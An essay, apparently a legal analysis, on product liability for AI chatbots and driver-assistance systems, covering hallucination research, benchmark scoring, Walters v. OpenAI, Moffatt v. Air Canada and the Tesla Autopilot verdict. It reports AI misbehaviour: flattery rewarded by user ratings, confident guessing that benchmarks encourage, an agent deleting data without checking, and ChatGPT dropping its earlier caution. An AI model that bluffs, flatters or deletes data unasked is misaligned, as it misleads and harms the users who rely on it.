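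OpenAI classes the case as a violation of its usage policies and probably not of the Model Spec, depending on whether the user had revealed an intention to deceive. If the user went on to mislead someone, the company would consider it human misuse and might act against the account. This is a fair judgement of who is more to blame, and it matches DeepMind's category of misuse. But it makes no difference to the person who received the message, and it draws attention away from a problem OpenAI could fix, which is that ChatGPT abandoned its own earlier caution.

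### Whose standards the judges apply

A written rule covers only the cases its writers anticipated or that a reader can fit under its wording. Users' reactions can reveal problems that a company's rules barely address, and Sheahan proposes using those reactions to find gaps in the Model Spec.

The study still measures success largely by the developer's standards. Its main result counts violations of the Spec, it compares most of its examples with particular passages of the Spec, and experts, not the affected users, decided how serious each fault was. The judge uses the user's reaction to decide where to look, but what counts as a fault depends mostly on OpenAI's idea of good behaviour. The main result would therefore leave out anything that the Spec allowed but users had good reason to resent.

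For one comparison in a later OpenAI study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag anything it judged misaligned in replies from 15 models made by four companies, without a fixed list of faults. They warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. The ranking barely changed when they repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the two judges could share the same bias.

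The same study offers outsiders a partial way to check such results. It used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The researchers had newer models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of them. Failure rates in the rewritten replies typically predicted those in ChatGPT's real traffic to within a factor of three or four, but the predictions were much worse for agent-related faults. This approach also can't reproduce the January study, because no user reads the rewritten replies or reacts to them.

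### Harm without a complaint

A search for worsening moods will tend to miss users who are content while the model harms them, as with sycophancy. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases by rating 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort beliefs. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average.

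Some users had adopted and acted on conspiracy theories that the chatbot endorsed. Most of them still believed the theories and expressed no regret. Others had sent messages that the chatbot wrote for them and later regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". A judge looking for changes of mood could find users in the second group, but only those who returned to the conversation to complain.

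Harm that appears later is hard to find for the same reason. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, and they point out that people sometimes take years to recognise that they have lost themselves in a relationship. Even the macro's user might have noticed the missing rows a month later and asked a colleague for help instead of ChatGPT. People outside the conversation, such as the girl or the recipient of the gift-card message, leave no reaction for a judge to read.

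### Reactions and reasonable expectations

A user's bad mood does not measure how safe people expect a product to be, and neither do the ratings of the flattering update. The mood is also one person's reaction after the event, whereas Baxter wrote in *Soule* of "commonly accepted minimum safety assumptions".

One person's belief about a product may prove little. In a 1986 case discussed in *Soule*, a woman testified that she had expected her breast implants to last a lifetime without leaking. Her surgeon and another expert said failures were to be expected, and the appeal court upheld a finding that she had not proved a defect under the consumer test.

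Surprise is better evidence when almost anyone would share it. In another case from the 1980s, a metal plate on a loading dock flew apart and injured a worker, hours after a forklift had struck the plate. The court thought a juror who knew nothing about such plates might reasonably conclude, "Whatever the user may have expected from that contraption, it certainly wasn't that." The macro's user could argue something similar, but less easily, because the code was supposed to delete something.

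People's judgments of a product also depend on whether they are asked before or after it causes harm. Masterman and Viscusi (2020), in *The Specific Consumer Expectations Test for Product Defects*, asked people to choose between risky products and later to decide how to punish the makers of defective ones. Before any defect appeared, participants tolerated the risk that a product would do the opposite of what it was meant to do. Once it had done so and hurt someone, they wanted much heavier penalties than for other defects.

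Something similar happens with chatbots. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues showed 5,151 American AI users a chatbot's answer, in most cases with sources or a statement of its confidence. These additions affected people's impressions of the chatbot at first, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. Someone who already knows how a conversation ended is therefore an unreliable source on what people expected beforehand. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), which records users' thoughts about their conversations with chatbots, may have the same problem because users report their expectations only after finishing a task.

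### What surveys have found

Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American users of AI in May 2025. About 81% had received a false or inaccurate answer in the previous month. On average, they rated chatbots' accuracy at 3.39 out of 5 and neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume answers are accurate until proven otherwise. But 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health advice, compared with 42% for role-play and games. A developer could cite the 81% figure to argue that nobody expects a chatbot to be reliable. An injured user could reply that people want a warning when an error could hurt them, although people can want a warning without expecting one.

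There is less evidence about AI systems that take actions. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with tools. When the task was to email a professor, the students rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65 out of 5. Even when they considered the result a success, some regretted delegating a task because the agent had not shown them what it was about to do. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 39 of 48 participants preferred an agent that asked for confirmation at intermediate steps to one that asked only at the end. These results suggest that people would want to be asked before code deletes their data, but both groups were small and the computer science students were not typical consumers.

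OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public opinion with the company's own rules for its models, the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to questions chosen because people might reasonably disagree about them. Their preferences matched those of a model applying the Spec about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This is some evidence that the developer's written intentions are close to what people want. However, OpenAI chose the questions, and the comparison relied on an AI model's interpretation of the Spec.

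The participants also disagreed with each other. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) contains the criteria that participants wrote for good answers. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion ruled out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another required an explanation of the Islamic context. There may be no "ordinary user" for questions like this. But courts are concerned only with minimum safety, and people probably agree much more about that than about what makes a good answer.

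### Evidence that would persuade a court

According to Mondaq's *use of sample surveys in product liability litigation*, litigants can use surveys to ask consumers how safe they expected a product to be. A claimant in California may not need one, because jurors can rely on their own experience, and many of them will have used a chatbot. A survey would be more useful if the judge doubted that users share any assumption about the danger, as the court did in the case of the toddler who drove a Tesla.

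In a good survey about the macro, researchers would ask a representative sample of users, before they had heard of any accident, whether they would expect a chatbot to warn them that its code deletes whole rows. The researchers would also need to record what advertising and warnings the users had seen. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found that describing a product as "AI-assisted" can raise people's expectations without making it work any better. None of the surveys above measures expectations of minimum safety in this way.

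Even a good survey might not reach the jury, because an expert normally has to present it. *Soule* limits expert evidence, which could exclude surveys in the cases where the consumer test applies most clearly and leave them usable mainly for specialised products.

Masterman and Viscusi propose a test that would make a defect easier to prove. A court would ask only whether a product had increased a risk that consumers expected it to reduce, as an airbag does if it explodes without a crash. A backup program that erased the only copy of a file would fail a similar test. The macro probably wouldn't fail, because its purpose was to delete data, so the court would balance its risks and benefits instead.

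Simulating the public could help people who can't afford a survey. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) used language models to repeat three studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts, with nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. But using simulations to establish what people expect of language models would raise the homework problem again. Legal scholars have also argued for two centuries over whether the "reasonable person" is average or ideal. Baxter's test has a similar ambiguity, because it requires assumptions to be "legitimate" as well as commonly accepted, and a survey can establish only whether they are commonly accepted.

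Even when people agree that an AI system behaved badly, jurors may not blame the company. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault in invented negligence cases, including one in which an AI system deleted a business's data without checking with anyone. In 37% of the responses to that case, jurors assigned some fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that the law does not allow this and asked them to divide the fault again. Across all the cases, in 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI system, jurors shifted at least part of its share to the victim or the user rather than giving it all to the company that deployed the system. Much of this came from jurors increasing everyone's share in proportion, but in 27% the victim or the user received more than a proportional increase would explain.

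## Chatbots that state falsehoods with confidence

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. It usually reads like a true one, so many users never notice the error or complain. If the error injures someone, jurors may feel that the user should have checked. How fair that is depends partly on whether the developer could have built a chatbot that admits more often that it doesn't know.

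### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, written mostly by OpenAI researchers, traces such errors to two stages of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate an enormous body of text. It can learn spelling this way because spelling has patterns. Birthdays have none, so a model can't work out a date it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining tends to produce errors even if every sentence in the text is true. They imagine using the model to sort a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and show that:

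**error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ**

V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of plausible false ones. A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is tiny. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and is usually small after pretraining. A model that can't tell the right date from a wrong one will classify dates no better than chance, with an error rate of one half. Doubling that error rate gives one, so the model will be wrong almost every time it names a date.

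A related result gives a rough minimum for the error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Facts that appear once matter because their number is a good guide to how many facts never appear. *PhantomBench* (2026) calls it well established that models invent more about rarer subjects. This is especially worrying in medicine and law, which are full of rare terms and where people ask a chatbot because they lack expertise.

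Post-training, the second stage, could teach the model to say "I don't know", but developers compare their models on tests that discourage that answer. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" below an answer that was partly invented.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. The model that answers "I don't know" to the rest scores 60. The model that guesses scores 70 and looks better, although it gives 30 false answers. The tests therefore give developers a reason to keep a model that guesses, though OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plainer account of the argument, adds that they do not directly cause hallucinations.

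Human raters may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training on their ratings can reward models for appearing knowledgeable. Ratings similarly encouraged ChatGPT's flattery.

### When answering pays

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to take points off for wrong answers. Say a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. A model that has probability p of being right can expect to score

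**p − k(1 − p)**

if it answers. This is more than zero, and so better than "I don't know", only if p is greater than k/(1 + k).

| Cost of a wrong answer (k) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

The first row shows ordinary marking, where any guess is worth making, even a guess at a birthday with a one in 365 chance of being right. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, that guess loses almost a full point on average. The penalty also reverses the ranking of the two imaginary models, because the guesser now scores 40 (70 minus 30) and the other model scores 60.

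Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and penalising wrong answers by t/(1 − t). (For a threshold of 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) They want this rule in the main tests that developers compete on, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence alongside nine others that reward guessing. Letting a model search the web helps, but if the search finds nothing useful, the model still does better to guess under ordinary marking.

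### What the 2026 figures measure

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including health and law. The firm revised the questions in October 2026 and removed those that had become too easy.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

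The first figure leaves out every question GPT-6.2 Astra got right. Of the remaining questions, the model answered 59% incorrectly and declined or only partly answered the others, so the figure does not mean that 59% of all its answers were false.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also reports a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together with the other published figures, this score allows an estimate of how each model handled 100 questions. The rate for Claude Fable 5.2, which has the best net score, is an estimate.

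| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | About 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

(One row adds up to 99 because of rounding.) GPT-6.2 Astra gave the second-most right answers, after Fable 5.2, so it must have given between about 12 and 20 wrong ones.

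The rate alone therefore exaggerates some differences. Fable 5.2's rate is about five times Carbon's, but it gave only two or three times as many wrong answers because it answered more questions correctly. The figures also depend heavily on the questions. In September, with the earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon's rate at 15%. A wrong answer also isn't always a guess, although the firm describes the rate as a tendency to guess. A model may have learned a falsehood from its training text and assign it high confidence.

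### A more cautious chatbot

Someone injured by a false answer could use these results to argue that a reasonable alternative design exists. Google has built two models that rarely give confident false answers, and this doesn't seem to make them expensive to run. On the firm's wider set of tests, Carbon cost about 23% less per task than Opus 5.5 at standard prices.

The comparison is suggestive, but Carbon and Opus 5.5 differ in many ways besides caution. A claimant would have a stronger case if they showed that the developer could have made the same model more cautious. Carbon's own results provide a little evidence for this. Its rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, although lowering the effort may also reduce the number of right answers.

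More cautious chatbots give fewer useful answers. Compared with Carbon, Opus 5.5 gave 7 more right answers per 100 questions and 12 more wrong ones. Carbon is the better design if a wrong answer does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which is true of most serious questions. Fable 5.2 gave 21 more right answers than Carbon and 7 more wrong ones, so Carbon is better only if a wrong answer does at least three times as much harm as a right one does good. A wrong answer about the dose of a medicine probably does that much harm, but one in a pub quiz probably doesn't.

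A developer can set different levels of caution for different subjects. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, far more people wanted to know when a chatbot was unsure about health than about games. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to base a test's penalties on real-world harm, because the harm depends on the use and the user. A jury's task is easier because it considers one injury from one use. It could reasonably decide that a chatbot should need much more confidence to answer a question about medication than one about football.

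The strongest argument for the developer is that refusals can also hurt people. Argon gave no full answer to about half the questions. Somebody who can't afford a doctor and gets "I don't know" may turn to a worse source, or do nothing. But a chatbot can also give the part of an answer it has high confidence in, mark the rest as uncertain, and explain when the question needs a doctor. A jury would need to know how well each model does this, and the test figures don't show it.

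### Walters v. OpenAI

The first American defamation case over a chatbot's output depended on whether anyone had believed what the chatbot wrote. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link he had given it. After further requests it wrote a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, had defrauded the group and embezzled its money. The actual lawsuit made no such accusation.

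Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company on May 19, 2025, without a trial. Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025) summarises two of her grounds. She found that no reasonable person in these circumstances would have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings. She also found that, even if someone had, Walters was a public figure and could not show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) adds that Riehl admitted he did not believe the summary.

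The disclaimers were persuasive partly because Riehl was a journalist researching a story, and ChatGPT had just told him that it couldn't open the document. A frightened patient at home has much less reason for doubt. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) quotes Cason as referring to a reasonable reader "in [the journalist]'s position", so her reasoning allows for a different result with a different reader.

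Walters was a bystander to the conversation, and he lost partly because of warnings OpenAI had given to someone else. This makes sense in defamation law, which protects a person's reputation among other people, and Riehl thought no worse of him. It would make much less sense for a physical injury. In *Elmore*, a warning to the driver of the station wagon would not have protected the people in the oncoming car.

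### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A Canadian tribunal reached the opposite conclusion about reliance. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the airline did not give the reduction after the trip, as another page of the site explained, and it refused to pay.

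In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal person. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot's answer included a link to the correct page, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't.

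Moffatt had a stronger reason than Riehl to trust the answer, because an airline ought to know its own fares. Nothing in the link suggested that the answer beside it might be false, so it was a much weaker disclaimer than ChatGPT's repeated warnings. A company that uses a chatbot to explain its own rules will probably struggle to argue that customers shouldn't have believed it.

Neither Cason nor the tribunal was deciding whether a design was defective, so neither had to consider whether a safer model was available. Cason decided what a reader would have understood, and the tribunal found Air Canada negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Strict liability would not have covered the losses either, since Walters complained of damage to his reputation and Moffatt had lost money. Air Canada was a deployer, and the tribunal had very little information about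 its chatbot, which may not have been a language model.

Other legal systems might also treat a case like Moffatt's as one about poor service. In *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) classify false information about a refund policy as a "deficiency in services" under India's consumer law. They point out that the law does not cover free services, so it may not help people who use a free chatbot.

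### Medical advice

Two suits against OpenAI in California state courts involve physical injuries, the kind of harm strict liability was designed to cover. Both contain only allegations so far. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor alleges ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says he delayed getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes the other suit, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026 allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for gradually reducing the medication that was keeping her alive.

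The epilepsy case shows that checking for false statements can miss a dangerous answer. Every sentence in a schedule for reducing a drug might be true in general, yet the schedule could still kill a particular patient. If the allegation is true, the fault was in answering at all. Suppose a bad schedule does 99 times as much harm as a good one does good. By the formula above, a chatbot should then offer a schedule only if its confidence that the schedule is good exceeds 99%. Its confidence can hardly be that high when it may never have had the patient's medical records.

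OpenAI could point to its warnings in both cases, but the American Law Institute now gives warnings less weight than it once did. Its 1965 commentary treated a product as not defective if it carried a warning and was safe for anyone who followed the warning. Under its 1998 commentary, a warning is no substitute for a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes is a weak defence even under the older view. It tells users to check the answer but not which part is doubtful, and a patient who has to ask for a drug schedule probably can't judge one herself.

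### Honest errors and bluffs

Under a narrow definition based on the developer's intent, such as DeepMind's, an honest error is not misalignment. But not all hallucinations are honest errors. As with the glue on the pizza, the classification depends on whether the model contained a sign of the problem. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity contains signals of how likely it is to be right. A drug schedule that the model presented as certain despite internal signals that it was likely to be wrong would probably count as misalignment, while a falsehood picked up from a bad website, with no internal sign of doubt, would not.

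A developer's written rules are easier to apply. OpenAI lists honesty among the values in its Model Spec, which is hard to reconcile with stating a guess confidently. But if the company then chooses models by their scores on tests that reward guessing, it is training for behavior that conflicts with its own rules, much as it did with flattery.

### Errors that everyone expects

The consumer-expectations test seems to suit hallucinations well, since most people don't expect a product to make things up. But people are learning to expect false answers from AI, and most of the AI users whom Warren and colleagues surveyed had recently received one. If a product is defective only when it is less safe than people expect, every widely reported error makes the next one a little easier to excuse. A company could speed this up with disclaimers, which cost almost nothing. The test would then be circular,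 because courts would judge products against expectations that people had formed by using those products.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal case in New York, lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge penalised them. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) describes how lawyers in the early cases said they had not known that AI could fabricate. Since 2024, bar associations have advised lawyers to understand the tools before relying on them, which makes that excuse much harder to use. As AI's tendency to fabricate has become better known, responsibility has shifted towards the user.

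This is reasonable for lawyers, because they can look up a case and their clients pay them to do so. It also concerns only the lawyers' own duties, and a product may be defective even if the lawyer using it was careless. Restrepo and colleagues note that courts have no settled doctrine on product liability for such errors. In California, jurors can reduce an award if the injured person was partly at fault, so they can take a user's failure to check into account without deciding that the design was acceptable.

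The usual reply to the charge of circularity is that the legal test depends on what people are justified in expecting, not on what they predict. The word "expect" covers both. A parent who expects a teenager home by eleven, in the sense of being entitled to it, may also expect him to be late. In *Soule*, Baxter required consumers' assumptions to be "legitimate" as well as widely shared, and Nevada's test refers to a reasonable consumer. On this reading, people who have grown used to invented medical advice are still entitled to better.

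This reply is right about how the test ought to work, but it has two weaknesses. First, the 1965 commentary measured danger against the knowledge common in the community, which sounds much more like a prediction, and some states still use similar wording. Second, the reply needs a way to decide which expectations are justified. If people may expect whatever a careful developer could have achieved at a reasonable cost, jurors must again compare Carbon with Opus 5.5, and the consumer test adds little to risk-utility balancing. A company's advertising could provide a more independent answer, since people are surely justified in expecting roughly what the seller promised.

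Users' familiarity with chatbot errors is also a weaker excuse than the objection assumes. People know that brakes sometimes fail but don't expect it of the car they are driving, and Baxter gave failing brakes as a plain case for the consumer test. Similarly, knowing that chatbots make mistakes doesn't tell a user which answer is wrong. Restrepo and colleagues argue that a run of accurate answers makes matters worse, because the user relaxes just before the error. Their theory of the error's timing comes from a greatly simplified model, but the point about trust doesn't depend on it. After fifty good answers, a patient who knows that chatbots can be wrong may still have no reason to doubt the next one.

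## Tesla's Autopilot and the expectations that marketing creates

Tesla's advertising raised people's expectations of Autopilot, the driver-assistance system in its cars, while its disclaimers lowered them. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held the company partly responsible for a death in a 2019 crash with Autopilot engaged. Law360 describes the verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla* as the first to find Autopilot defective.

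### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S with Autopilot on, on a two-lane road near his home in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot's cruise control managed the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, and Autosteer kept the car in its lane. The system limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that kind of road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and had reached 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

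In the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the undisputed facts. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alarm or brake for them. About a minute earlier, it had displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it.

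Autopilot was a "Level 2" system, which can steer and control speed but needs a driver who watches the road. McGee accepted that watching the road was his job, but in three months the car had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. After a lockout, he would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and switch Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

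### What Tesla told drivers

Tesla told drivers in the owner's manual to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, and never to depend on emergency braking to avoid a collision. Card Sound Road was not a highway or limited-access road, but the software let McGee use Autopilot there. He never read the manual, which was on the car's touchscreen.

Tesla's marketing gave a different impression. According to one company video, the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and the car was driving itself. Tesla had staged parts of the video, and one of its cars crashed during filming. In September 2016, Elon Musk, the chief executive, said that the radar would detect anything dense in the car's path, even "an alien spaceship", and that with Autosteer on, the car would most likely brake to a complete stop. A month later, he said that Teslas on Autopilot were already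 safer than human drivers. But Tesla (2025) pointed out in a post-trial motion that he had also cautioned that Autopilot did not account for stop signs or traffic lights.

There is no evidence that McGee had heard any of Musk's claims. He had probably watched videos online, including one of people driving Teslas with their hands off the wheel. He thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car.

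In findings that Bloom quotes, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, later called the name "Autopilot" misleading because it "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control". It also warned that drivers might trust the system too much. Other carmakers generally used more modest words, such as "assist". NHTSA also found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive.

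The evidence that the name "Autopilot" confused people is weaker than critics suggest. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, admitted that she had no scientific study showing this. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. That is a small minority, but it is still a lot of drivers to be wrong about whether they need to watch the road.

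### The verdict

In Florida, an injured person can prove a design defect by the consumer-expectations test, the risk-utility test or both. In the order, Bloom describes the risk-utility test as requiring a reasonable alternative design. The state's standard jury instruction, as Tesla quotes it, is broader and has jurors decide whether "the risk of danger in the design outweighs the benefits".

The claimants argued that Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for, monitored drivers too weakly, and failed to brake or sound an alarm. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Tesla complained in its motion that nothing showed which of these theories the jury had accepted, so it is unclear whether jurors relied on drivers' expectations or on a balance of risks. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that the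 jurors agreed with the first two theories.

The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled with the claimants, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

Bloom let the jury consider punitive damages partly because Tesla had not responded to a safety recommendation it knew about. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports that the jury instructions ruled out any sum that would destroy Tesla financially.

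In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). By July the case was before a federal appeals court. The Chinese news site ifeng Tech (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That would reduce them to about $128 million.

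### A car that worked as designed

The car largely met the developer-intent standard. Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect claim before trial because nothing indicated that McGee's Autopilot had departed from Tesla's intended design. She rejected as "specious" the claimants' argument that the claim should stay open because experts had not yet settled how to classify mistakes in developing AI software.

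According to Tesla, emergency braking was meant to respond only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane. The car detected the Tahoe through a "shadow mode", which collected data for future features. The designers had deliberately not connected this mode to the brakes, because braking for objects outside the lane could cause other crashes. In DeepMind's terms, the designers would presumably endorse the reason the car failed to brake, so this was not misalignment.

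However, Tesla had described its intentions in more than one way. According to the manual, Autopilot was for highways, but the software did not enforce that. Musk's remarks about the radar indicated that Tesla meant the car to brake for large objects in its path, yet it hit one. As with ChatGPT's flattery, whether the system behaved as its developer intended depends on which of the company's statements and choices represent its intent.

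Tesla's best argument about user expectation is that no ordinary driver expects a car to stop while he is pressing the accelerator. This is a good answer to the complaint about braking but a weaker one to the complaint about the missing alarm, since an alarm would not have overruled McGee, and Musk had spoken of "superhuman sensors". Most people probably have no particular expectations about how a car monitors its driver, so a California judge following *Soule* might have sent that question to the risk-utility test.

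The claimants' case looks strongest under the risk-utility test. Their expert Alan Moore suggested disabling Autosteer for a week after three forced disengagements. This would have almost no effect on attentive drivers, while a man with 23 lockouts in three months would have spent much of that time without Autosteer. Restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would have made it less useful to more drivers. Cadillac already restricted its system this way, but Tesla replied that Cadillac's system was hands-free and that no other model among more than 70 had such a limit.

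These changes might not have prevented the crash. Drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign, and Cummings conceded that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have been using his phone in another car. The jury's decision to put two thirds of the fault on McGee seems reasonable, whichever test it used for Tesla's share.

### When a company's claims should count

Bloom admitted Musk's general statements about Autopilot because they could help jurors decide what an ordinary consumer would have expected. She excluded statements that were clearly about the future or about fully self-driving cars. When she considered whether the danger of relying on Autopilot was obvious, she held that it did not matter whether McGee had heard Tesla's claims, because the legal test is based on a reasonable person.

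The same statements mattered less to other issues in the case. The negligent misrepresentation claim failed because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla told them. According to Tesla, Bloom also ruled that Musk's statements could not support punitive damages because McGee had never heard them. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports a similar dispute in a separate suit over Tesla's self-driving claims, in which Tesla argued that nobody had shown that every buyer saw the statement at issue. The Ninth Circuit later undid the class action, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*.

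For a design defect, Bloom's approach seems right. People often learn about a product from news reports, friends and its name without seeing the original advertisement. So a developer's claim should help define what users can expect if it describes what the product can do now, is specific enough to act on, and has spread widely enough to affect ordinary users. The remark about the alien spaceship meets these conditions despite the joke, but Musk's 2017 prediction that owners would be able to sleep in their cars in about two years does not. His statement two days before the crash that Autopilot would need to detect hands on the wheel for "at least six months" is harder to classify, because it sounds like a forecast but implies that the system is already nearly good enough.

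Tesla objects that liability for such remarks would discourage companies from making "visionary projections". This is not very persuasive, because a company can still talk about the future if it makes clear that it is doing so. A better objection is that two cars with identical software could get different verdicts if one maker called its system Autopilot and the other called it Lane Assist. But if NHTSA is right, the name Autopilot makes drivers trust the system more, so the two cars would not be equally safe. The claimants' lawyers treated the name as one of the things Tesla could have designed differently, and changing a name costs very little. Under the risk-utility test, it also doesn't matter that most drivers understood the system, because if even 7% of a million owners believed their cars could drive themselves, 70,000 people would be relying on that belief.

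A standard based on marketing gives bystanders weaker protection. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this was the first Autopilot case with a third-party victim. Benavides Leon and Angulo had bought nothing from Tesla, and the company's promises to its customers had no bearing on how safe the two were entitled to be. If Tesla had advertised modestly and McGee had still looked away, the victims' injuries would have been the same, but their case under the consumer-expectations test would have been weaker.

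### Safer than whom

Musk's claim that Autopilot was "safer than human drivers" left open which drivers he meant. The choice of comparator can decide a case:

| Comparator | The car on Card Sound Road | Main weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A careful driver | Fails, because the junction was visible from at least 1,000 feet | Few people are always careful |
| An average driver | Probably fails, though some people run that stop sign | The average includes drunk and sleepy drivers |
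| Another system | Passes on braking, by Tesla's tests of other 2019 cars, but Cadillac did better on limiting where drivers could use the system | A whole industry can be too lax |
| Its own record over all miles | One crash can't settle it | The result depends on which miles are counted |

Florida law gives some weight to other systems, because jurors must consider the state of the art at the time of manufacture. The first two comparisons fit Autopilot badly, because a human was also supposed to be driving.

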